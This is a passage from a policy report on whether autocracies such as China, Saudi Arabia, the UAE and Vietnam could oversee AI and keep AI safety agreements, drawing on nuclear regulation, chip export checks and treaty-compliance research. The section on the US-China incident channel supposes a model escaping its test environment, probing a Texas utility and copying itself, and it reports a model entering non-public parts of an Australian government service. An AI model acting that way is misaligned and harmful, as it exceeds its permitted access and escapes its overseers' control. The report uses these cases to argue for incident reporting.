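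Yang (2026), who discussed the study at a conference, has doubts about this part. The satellite data cover squares 10 kilometres wide, so a city could produce the same pattern without tampering by moving dirty businesses a few kilometres away from a station. A city might also hire the company it already knows because that is convenient. But Yang also describes a case in Linfen, a city in northern China, that is hard to explain innocently. Tampering there lowered the readings by 30–50%. Police detained 16 people, including employees of the monitoring company, and a court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison.

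American officials sometimes manipulate air monitoring too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors in the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas where officials seemed to shut down clusters of monitors strategically. Their method differs too much from Greenstone and colleagues' to show how much worse the problem is in China.

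An AI agency could copy part of the Chinese reform by having data centres automatically report how many chips they are using. A model's dangerous abilities are harder to report this way, because there is no measurement like PM10 for them and satellites can't check them. Outside testing companies may also become too friendly with developers, much as the pollution monitors did with cities. Open models are easier to check because foreign researchers can download and test them.

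### The UAE's nuclear regulator

The UAE's nuclear regulator has most of the powers that the country's AI bodies lack, though it too was created by decree. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then the UAE's president, created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in September 2009. Three months later, as ruler of Abu Dhabi, he created the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation to own and run the country's reactors. Although he founded both, he kept the regulator and the company much further apart than the Gulf's AI regulators are from AI companies.

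The UAE's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* bars board members of FANR, the country's nuclear regulator, from taking part directly or indirectly in any activity it regulates. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent Sheikh Tahnoun from chairing both G42 and the Abu Dhabi council that oversees it. Only FANR can license a reactor, and its inspectors may enter a site at any time. It must publish its licences, penalties and inspection summaries, except for confidential material. A licensed company must give FANR any safety information it asks for, including the trade secrets of the company's suppliers.

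FANR also relied on foreign expertise. According to MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009), its first director general was William Travers, a former adviser to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards. Travers had earlier been the top staff official at the American nuclear regulator. But the board members who voted on licences had to be Emirati citizens.

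At the UAE's invitation, 13 regulators from 12 countries spent ten days in December 2011 comparing FANR's work with international standards. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), rates FANR's effective independence as "high and satisfactory". That judgement rests partly on what FANR's own managers and a board member told the team. But the team criticised the arrangements, noting that it could find no way to appeal to a court or any other outside body against the board's decisions.

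The IAEA continued to send review teams to the UAE. A later mission, before the first reactor started, made ten recommendations and seven suggestions, according to Technical Review Middle East's *IAEA reviews the UAE's nuclear development*. After start-up, another team found that the operator had fully addressed the findings of a 2017 safety review (World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*). FANR was still inspecting the plant regularly in 2026 (Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience*, 2026).

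FANR is still not independent of the country's rulers. The Cabinet appoints its board for three-year terms and can replace a member for "any action that conflicts with the Authority's interests or objectives", which could mean almost anything. In 2011 its chairman sent his annual report to the minister of presidential affairs, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who now chairs the ministerial council for AI.

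The best evidence that FANR matters is that it did not license the country's first reactor to operate until February 2020, although the reactor was due to supply electricity in 2017. The operator had taken longer than planned to prepare its staff, and it announced the delays itself, so this does not prove that FANR overruled anybody. Still, one of the country's most prestigious projects waited about three years for a licence, and nothing similar has happened to an Emirati AI project.

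### Why nuclear suppliers could ask for more

The UAE needed a foreign company to build its reactors. It chose a Korean one, but the design included American technology, so it also needed American approval. In May 2009, four months before the nuclear decree, the UAE and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in which the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. Either process can provide material for a bomb. If the UAE broke the promise, the United States could end its cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The UAE also put the ban into its own law, and in 2012 it signed its first contracts to buy fuel from foreign companies.

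The UAE had already renounced enrichment in its 2008 nuclear policy, so the promise cannot have originated in the American agreement. The government seems to have understood from the start that suppliers would need reassurance. It consulted them while drafting the policy, then showed the draft nuclear law to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States and used their comments. A serious accident would also have been a disaster for a small country that gets most of its drinking water from the Gulf. Prestige, investment and fear of an accident all gave the rulers reason to create a strong regulator, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

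AI agencies have only a few of FANR's features. Gulf governments can hire foreign experts for AI as they did for reactors, and foreign suppliers have similar leverage because the best chips come from abroad. But the US government has used that leverage mainly to control who can get and use the chips, and a Gulf ruler can meet those conditions without letting anyone test his company's models. Chips also work for years after delivery, while reactors regularly need new fuel, so a chip supplier's leverage depends more on the buyer wanting newer chips.

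No international body inspects AI regulators as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones, and governments have not agreed on standards that such a body could apply. Timing also mattered, because FANR existed before the UAE had a nuclear company, whereas G42 was already rich and well connected when Abu Dhabi created its AI council. China is less exposed to this kind of outside pressure because it builds its own frontier models and increasingly its own chips. Vietnam depends on foreign models and investment, so suppliers could in principle ask its government for more. But its AI law already gives the ministry more formal authority over private developers than the UAE's federal AI bodies are known to have.

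| State | Independence | Information | Technical capacity | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Crown prince chairs both SDAIA and Humain | Voluntary self-assessment; register proposed | Researchers inside SDAIA, but no known frontier testing | None required for AI |
| UAE | Cabinet or ruling family controls the AI bodies | No known duty on private developers to report model risks | State-backed AI laboratories, with no clear role in regulation | None required for AI; repeated IAEA reviews for nuclear power |
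| China | Party control, though most developers are private | Filings for public chatbots, little on internal models | Strong, but testers cannot stop a release | None required; foreigners can test open models |
| Vietnam | A ministry enforces, and the cabinet can change the rules | Providers classify their own systems and notify the ministry of riskier ones | No frontier developer, and little sign of frontier testing | Conformity checks for high-risk systems, no international review |

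## The AI safety agreements autocracies have joined

China and the Gulf monarchies have signed several international texts on AI safety, but none of these texts would give foreign inspectors access to laboratories. Outside checks have gone furthest in the Gulf, where American officials monitor imported chips. This monitoring is a condition of the chips' sale and provides little information about the safety of the models trained on them.

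### Who signed what

| Text | Joined | Stayed out or opposed | Binding | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | China, Saudi Arabia, UAE, US | Russia (not invited) | No | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, US | China | No | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Companies from China, the UAE, the US and elsewhere | | No | Publish a safety framework |
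| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | US (signed only) | China, Gulf monarchies | Yes, after ratification | Periodic reports |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | China, UAE | US, Britain | No | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | China, US | | No | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025–26 | Most UN members, including China | US | No | None for states |
| Hague call on military AI, 2023 | China, US | Russia (not invited) | No | None |
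| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | US | China | No | None |
| A Coruña text on military AI, 2026 | 35 states | China, US | No | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China, Pakistan and others | Major Western democracies | Unclear | None known |

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and policy but did not commit to testing any particular model or stopping one that failed testing.

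The company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 are the most specific in the table. The first 16 signatories included Zhipu from China and two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Companies could leave out details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. G42 published its framework in February 2025, with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It deserves some credit for this, though it wrote its own thresholds and no outsider can enforce them. The Chinese signatories had still not kept their promise that summer.

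The only binding treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Neither China nor any Gulf monarchy has signed it. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so not signing it doesn't show that they would refuse a binding treaty on dangerous models.

Democracies have sometimes refused to sign texts that autocracies signed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain rejected. The British government said the text lacked practical detail and did not deal properly with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined China in endorsing a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. That same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117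 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its new scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reviews research but has no power to require developers to provide it.

China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members with that priority may be reluctant to support limits on who can get a powerful model.

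China has become less willing to sign agreements on military AI. It joined the call to action at The Hague in 2023. In September 2024, it declined the more detailed Seoul blueprint, which asked for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. By the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had also stopped signing.

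The number of agreements a government has signed is a poor measure of its cooperation, because signing a text that imposes no duties gives up almost nothing, and a government may refuse to sign only because it dislikes the wording. By that measure, China would look more cooperative than the United States.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It was narrower than the Seoul blueprint because it left out the warning systems and analysis that inform such a decision. The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office, and in mid-2026 Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between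 the two countries.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement.

Before the talks resumed, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments still used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but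 the Chinese list of results calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China, 2026, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*).

Otherwise the two announcements match closely. Both say the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

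Trump's public position was much less cooperative. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

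Xi and Trump next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Chinese government had not mentioned such an exchange, and neither does its account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated his position on human control, but the account records no new AI agreement.

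Two larger claims about Shenzhen come from American television interviews.

| Claim | Chinese government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Published | Published |
| New AI dialogue (May 2026) | Announced | No matching statement |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Published | Published |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Not in its public accounts | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
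| "Minimum guardrails" (19 November 2026) | Not in its account of the meeting | Trump, in an interview |
| Human involvement in military decisions (19 November 2026) | Not in its account of the meeting | Bessent, in an interview |

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to a news aggregator (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Without a definition, the agreement gives neither side anything to comply with. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

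Bessent's claim is more specific, but its scope is unclear. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would affect a drone that chooses its own targets, and perhaps a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The second would permit both and forbid very little that either army is likely to want. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

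The evidence for the military understanding is an American official's description of a private conversation. Beijing's silence isn't a denial, because governments leave many things out of their accounts of these meetings. But both sides published the nuclear statement in Lima, so they can record a shared position when they want to, and Beijing has published nothing similar about Shenzhen.

### An incident channel without instructions

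The incident channel is the most practical measure the United States and China have agreed on, but neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who will staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Suppose a model at a Shanghai laboratory escapes from its test environment and starts probing the computers of an electricity company in Texas.

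1. The laboratory notices and has to decide whom to tell. It may first try to fix the problem quietly.
2. An official in Beijing has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The model has not damaged anything yet, and there is no agreed threshold.
3. Somebody has to send the alert. A trade official helped to set up the channel, but the internet regulator and the security services are more likely to know what happened.
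4. Somebody in Washington has to receive it and decide whether to believe it. An accident and a state cyberattack could look the same from Texas.
5. The Americans will want to know how the model got out and whether it left copies of itself. Nothing published obliges Beijing to answer.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria at the fourth step, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. He cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model for crisis communication.

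The same problems would arise if the countries were reversed. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have had to decide whether to tell China, probably before it knew how far the intrusion went.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body to fill these gaps. The body would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. Its subgroups would bring in engineers, companies and cybersecurity officials. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The paper concludes that such dialogues can last if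 meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has thus withheld communication when it is angry, which is when an AI channel would matter most. Requiring each side to acknowledge an alert within, say, an hour would be a useful early test, since complying would reveal no secrets.

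Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting by sharing technical information that neither side considers sensitive. This would give staff some practice working together before an emergency, but it would not show whether either government would admit to an embarrassing accident.

### Negotiators who cannot give the orders

Even two willing governments would struggle to run the channel because, according to Asia Society, expertise is separated from authority on both sides.

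Most of Washington's AI experts are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now. In an executive order that month, the president asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but they can refuse. Treasury leads the talks with China, although it has few staff working on AI and little background in it.

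China's foreign ministry can discuss principles abroad but cannot direct the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the army. The commerce ministry has more leverage through export controls, though the planning commission can step in on sensitive cases. CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutes, includes people who could advise both. According to Asia Society, the officials who matter most may be those who can explain AI risks to Xi, such as his chief of staff Cai Qi, and few of them meet Americans.

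Central control does not necessarily make oversight easier. Xi could probably override the fragmentation among China's agencies in a crisis, but Asia Society describes it as deliberate, because he has balanced senior leaders against one another and their agencies check each other's power. This arrangement protects him from rivals, but it also makes it harder for his negotiators to promise anything on behalf of the whole government.

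Mistrust makes the technical work harder too. Chinese researchers say they can't assess a model's safety properly without access to it, which sounds to many in Washington like a request for American technology. Cybersecurity is an obvious shared risk, but each government would have to discuss it with a country it suspects of hacking. Nuclear and biological risks may be easier to start with, because neither side wants a third party to get such weapons. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024, so it at least has relevant experience.

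Asia Society thinks the Geneva talks failed mainly because they were run by generalist diplomats instead of institutions with technical capacity and authority over models. This may be right, but the talks also ended when a president who had made AI safety a priority was succeeded by one who had not, and better staffing might not have saved them. The democratic side changed course after an election, while Xi remained in power and kept asking for a dialogue. This doesn't show that Xi is a reliable partner, because nobody has yet asked him to do anything difficult under one of these agreements.

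Another risk of putting trade negotiators in charge is that either side could easily suspend the AI channel over a dispute about soybeans. Bessent handles AI, tariffs and farm purchases with the same Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, although this also gives both men an incentive to keep talking.

### American checks on Gulf chips

The Gulf monarchies have accepted much more intrusive checks than any in the US-China agreements, because they wanted American chips. Since late 2023, companies have needed an American licence to export the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

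G42 started making concessions before the largest deals. It removed equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Both steps were a sacrifice, because China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an arrangement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

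In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security monitoring compliance. The department did not publish the detailed conditions, and American law generally keeps licence information confidential.

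A public rule from October 2024 gives an idea of what such conditions can contain. It lets a foreign data centre apply for trusted status to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must describe its physical and computer security, its network, and its current and likely customers. It must also keep records, report to the bureau and admit American officials for on-site reviews. The licences for G42 and Humain may be stricter or looser.

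| Subject | What American officials would probably learn | What a Gulf company could probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Deliveries and storage, with visits to check | Little |
| Customers | Who they are and whether they have links to China | Details of lawful customers' work |
| Security | Guards, access controls and network design | Weaknesses that nobody has found |
| Training runs | Perhaps their size, if the conditions ask for usage records | Purpose, methods and training data |
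| Dangerous abilities | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Test results and internal incidents |
| Domestic surveillance | Perhaps that a ministry is a customer | What the ministry does with the system |

The first three rows match the US government's worry that China might get the chips or rent them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department again tightened its limits, which now cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". Gulf operators therefore have to know their customers even better.

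The owners can tolerate these checks fairly easily. The inspectors come from a country both monarchies rely on for defence, and they visit commercial sites rather than palaces or military bases. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the Gulf rulers can be open enough to satisfy the supplier without showing it much that would help an attacker.

The threat to withhold chips is also still strong. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including its supporting equipment and cooling, 35,000 chips need 70 megawatts, only 1.4% of the five gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi complex. G42 therefore needs many more deliveries, and it could lose all of them after a serious breach.

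China has also admitted American inspectors to keep its companies supplied. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it could put companies that had bought American goods on a trade blacklist if their government kept blocking checks on them. By December, Chinese officials had cooperated with enough checks for the department to clear about 25 Chinese companies. Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions and had much less to lose, did not cooperate, and the department blacklisted nine Russian companies. This is good evidence that an autocracy's willingness to accept inspection depends on what it would lose by refusing. But most of the Chinese companies were ordinary businesses, and Beijing might have decided differently about a frontier AI laboratory.

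The Gulf arrangement has a weakness as a model for safety agreements, because the US government both checks the buyers and wants the sales. In May 2025 the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it builds at home. An American official who found a minor breach would have to consider what a public complaint might do to that investment. No penalty against G42 or Humain under these licences has come to light, but the conditions and reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have complied fully or the department has been lenient.

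### An admission that would be hard to fake

The Gulf monarchies accepted chip checks mainly to get the chips, which they received. China's motives for joining AI agreements are less clear.

Access to technology is probably one motive. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, in the same week that he promised to keep AI under human control. Yet he repeated that promise in Shenzhen three days after Washington had tightened the controls. This suggests that he doesn't talk about safety only to get chips, but the evidence is weak because repeating a promise takes little effort.

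Beijing's desire for status explains why it announced the dialogue in May before Washington had said anything. Because Trump rejects global rules so loudly, Xi can appear responsible merely by disagreeing. The new organisation in Shanghai suggests that China also wants to influence the rules, as does its preference for working through the UN, where it has many allies among developing countries. China may also be genuinely concerned, since its officials have described loss of control in detail at home, where doing so brings less diplomatic credit.

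Any of these motives would lead China to sign declarations and attend meetings, but they would lead to different behaviour if a leading Chinese laboratory had a serious accident that foreigners had not noticed. A government seeking status would hide the accident, because reporting it would be humiliating. One that wanted chips would hide it too, since Washington could use the report to justify tighter controls. If Beijing mainly wanted to shape the rules, it might describe the accident later in a form that suited its proposals. Only a government seriously worried about the danger would have a strong reason to send a prompt alert through the channel and answer the Americans' questions.

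Washington would have to rule out the simpler explanation that Beijing sent the alert because it expected American intelligence to discover the accident anyway. An alert about something the Americans had no sign of would be much more convincing. Both governments would probably keep the alert secret from the public, but American officials could still take it into account when deciding what to share in return. They could also send the first such alert themselves.

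For a Gulf state, the equivalent would be to let a foreign institute test an unreleased G42 or Humain model and publish the results, at a time when no chip licence depended on it. The state would also have to delay the release if the institute found something dangerous.

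## What statistical studies find about regime type and treaty compliance

AI safety agreements have so far required too little of autocracies to show whether they would comply with a demanding one. The best statistical evidence comes from studies of military threats, nuclear weapons, human rights and the environment. In several of these fields, the type of autocracy matters more than whether a country is an autocracy, and personalist rulers tend to have the worst records. But few of the studies look at treaties with inspections, and every compliance rate is hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join.

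### Why high compliance may show little

Governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already planned to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that high compliance may therefore show only that a treaty required little.

Suppose 50 democracies and 50 autocracies consider a treaty that bans a risky kind of AI training. In each group, 30 governments have no interest in such training and 20 want to do it. All the governments with no interest sign, since they have nothing to give up. Among those that want to do the training, 12 autocracies sign but only two democracies do, because democracies' courts might hold them to the treaty. The treaty then leads half of these latter signatories in each group to give up the training.

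| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Members with no interest in the training | 30 | 30 |
| Tempted members that the treaty holds back | 1 | 6 |
| Tempted members that cheat | 1 | 6 |
| Tempted governments that stay out | 18 | 8 |
| Members that comply | 31 of 32 (97%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |

The treaty stopped seven governments from going ahead with the training, six of them autocracies. It looks more effective than that because 67 of the 74 members complied, while all 26 non-members went ahead. Tempted members were equally likely to cheat whether they were democracies or autocracies, although democracies look more trustworthy.

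Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members, but no dataset records what a government privately intended when it signed. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, a promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, were more likely to leave those payments unrestricted. In a later study, published in 2005, Jana von Stein tried to account for these private intentions and concluded that the difference had much more to do with governments' reasons for promising than with the promise itself. Simmons also found that democracies were less likely to comply with the article. Kiesow Cortez lists this among several conflicting results about democratic cooperation.

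### How much the kind of autocracy matters

The case for trusting democracies more rests largely on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on his word. Jessica Weeks tested this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) by looking at how foreign governments responded to threats and attacks in 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If the target responded with military action, she took this as a sign that it doubted the challenger's resolve.

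Democracies were less likely than autocracies to meet a military response when Weeks grouped all autocracies together, but most of the difference disappeared when she separated them by type. Democracies, one-party states and monarchies in which the wider royal family holds high office each had about a 27% chance of meeting a military response. The figure was 48% for personalist rulers and 44% for new democracies. Weeks argues that senior party members or princes can remove a leader who embarrasses the country, while a personalist ruler controls the secret police and appointments, so his colleagues cannot safely plot against him. The result for monarchies probably fits the UAE better than Saudi Arabia, where the royal family now restrains the crown prince less.

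Weeks's measure is doubtful even for threats, which are very different from treaties. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that most disputes in the database involve no explicit demand. A government that seizes a foreign fishing boat, for example, may meet no military response because nobody thinks the boat is worth fighting over.

In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that one-party states cooperated more than other autocracies. They used data on events between governments from 1990 to 2004, which software had extracted from news reports. These events include friendly statements and visits, which don't show whether a government later kept its word. Autocracies may also cooperate for purposes that democracies dislike. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) add that autocracies acting together can reduce the prospects for democracy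 in their region.

*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) is the study that deals most directly with treaties, and it models signing and compliance together. Most kinds of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies. The exception was what Chyzh calls bossism, in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to keep them. The selection problem could produce this pattern, as in the invented example, if bosses sign more of the treaties they are tempted to break. Governments of every kind were also more likely to sign with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply afterwards, perhaps because they expected the boss to cheat.

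This matters for China because Chyzh puts one-party states in more than one category. If Xi now dominates the Communist Party as fully as some scholars believe, the reassuring results for one-party states may apply less to his government than to those of his predecessors.

### Who seeks nuclear weapons

Older studies found that regime type made little difference to whether a country sought nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that those studies missed the effect of personalist rule by treating all autocracies alike. In a draft of the article, Way and Weeks (2012) covered up to 188 countries between 1946 and 2009. For most of that period, they scored regimes on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. A country's score can change while the same party stays in power. For instance, they count China as personalist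 under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin.

Researchers disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks used two sets of dates. Personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power on one set and 7% on the other. For all other regimes, the figures were 2.7% and 2.1%. The gap remained after they controlled for a country's income, military resources and number of neighbours. They left a country's history of conflict out of their main models because personalist rulers get into more conflicts, so controlling for it would have hidden part of the effect of personalist rule. Adding it made little difference to the results.

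The main weakness of Way and Weeks's study is that it had only 15 or 17 cases of a country starting a nuclear weapons programme, depending on the dates used. When they analysed these starts alone, personalist regimes still seemed more likely to start one, but in the weakest version of the analysis, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if personalist rule had no effect. Seeking nuclear weapons is also not the same as breaking a treaty. About half of the programmes began before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it.

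Tokhi (2014), in *When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?*, measured compliance itself, using the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Middle East. For the chemical and biological treaties, an autocracy whose institutions had limited its ruler for at least 35 years had a predicted 70% chance of complying, compared with 46% where the ruler faced few limits. The gap was larger for the nuclear treaty. Compliance was also better where rival factions could influence policy and non-oil exports made up more of the economy. Tokhi's explanation is that people who earn their living from foreign trade want predictable relations with other countries. However, the sample covers only a few countries in one region, and the data can include only breaches that somebody discovered.

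Institutions may also restrain people other than the ruler. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014) found that autocracies with several parties in parliament protected investors better against dishonest company insiders, but a stronger parliament did not reliably reduce the risk that the state would seize investors' property. A parliament therefore may not be able to hold an autocrat to a treaty.

### Why torturers sign the torture convention

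Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that some autocracies that practice torture join the UN convention because they intend to break it. They studied 129 autocratic regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 55 signed.

The convention requires members to prosecute or extradite torturers found on their territory. A ruler who signs it and goes on torturing makes his own exile much riskier. Only someone determined to stay in power would accept that risk, so his opponents conclude that he will fight to the end, and some give up. With less opposition, he needs to torture a little less, but he doesn't stop.

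The evidence fits this account fairly well. Regimes that later signed were roughly 15% more likely than the others to have the worst of three torture ratings. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, also found that signatories stayed in power longer. Autocrats who had ratified no human rights treaties had about a 15% chance of losing office in their fifth year, compared with 9% for those who had ratified ten from a list of 20.

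But the treaties may not be the cause. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that the toughest rulers may both sign more often and stay in power longer. James Vreeland's explanation is that opposition parties press a dictator to sign and also provoke him to torture, because their activists keep testing the limits of what he allows. Some researchers who used different torture ratings found no difference in torture between countries that joined and countries that stayed out.

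The convention's effect on torture is also unclear. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that torture fell slightly among autocratic members relative to non-members. Daniel Hill, who compared members with similar non-members, found that ratification was associated with worse treatment of prisoners and other citizens. Monitors may look harder at a country after it joins, which could explain some of the apparent deterioration.

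Measured compliance depends heavily on how a study defines a breach. In *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, Powell and Staton (2009) count a state as a violator after one reported incident of state torture, and as a systematic violator after 50. On average, 83% of members break the Convention against Torture each year by the lower standard and 42% by the higher one. Both standards depend on reports, so a state where nobody dares to report torture may appear more compliant than it is.

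In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2015) found "almost no evidence" that aid, trade, investment or public praise increased after countries ratified four prominent human rights treaties. They could have missed rewards that came before ratification or went to only a few countries, but their result makes domestic motives for ratifying more likely. Nielsen suggested to MIT News that semi-autocratic leaders may sign to placate a new opposition without giving up power.

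This is almost the opposite of Hollyer and Rosendorff's account, in which the ruler signs to frighten his opponents. They found that opposition activity fell after signing, but people may stop protesting because they are hopeful or because they are afraid. Interviews with opposition leaders might show which reason is right better than more statistics would. Neither account fits the Gulf chip arrangements, in which a foreign reward was the main reason to agree.

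### Promises and results on the environment

In *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, Neumayer (2002) compared countries and found strong evidence that democracies sign and ratify more environmental agreements. They also join more environmental organisations and report more reliably under the convention on trade in endangered species. Neumayer could not observe commitment directly, so he used steps like these as substitutes. They do not establish compliance, since a country can submit every report on time even if its customs officers let ivory through.

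Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer measured political commitments and emissions separately in a 2009 study of climate policy in 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies made stronger commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Emissions are an imperfect measure of effort because they also depend on a country's wealth and industries. The data also end before 2008, when the Kyoto Protocol's limits on emissions first applied, so the study is better evidence of how governments responded to a shared problem than of whether they complied with a binding agreement.

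### Asking the officials

A survey experiment could avoid part of the selection problem, because the researchers decide what each treaty says. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev designed one in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* for 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. Each official considers several invented treaties that differ in subject, values, enforcement and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. The researchers can then estimate how much each feature, such as stronger enforcement, changes an official's wish to comply. They cannot choose which officials live in an autocracy, so a difference between the two groups could still have causes other than regime type.

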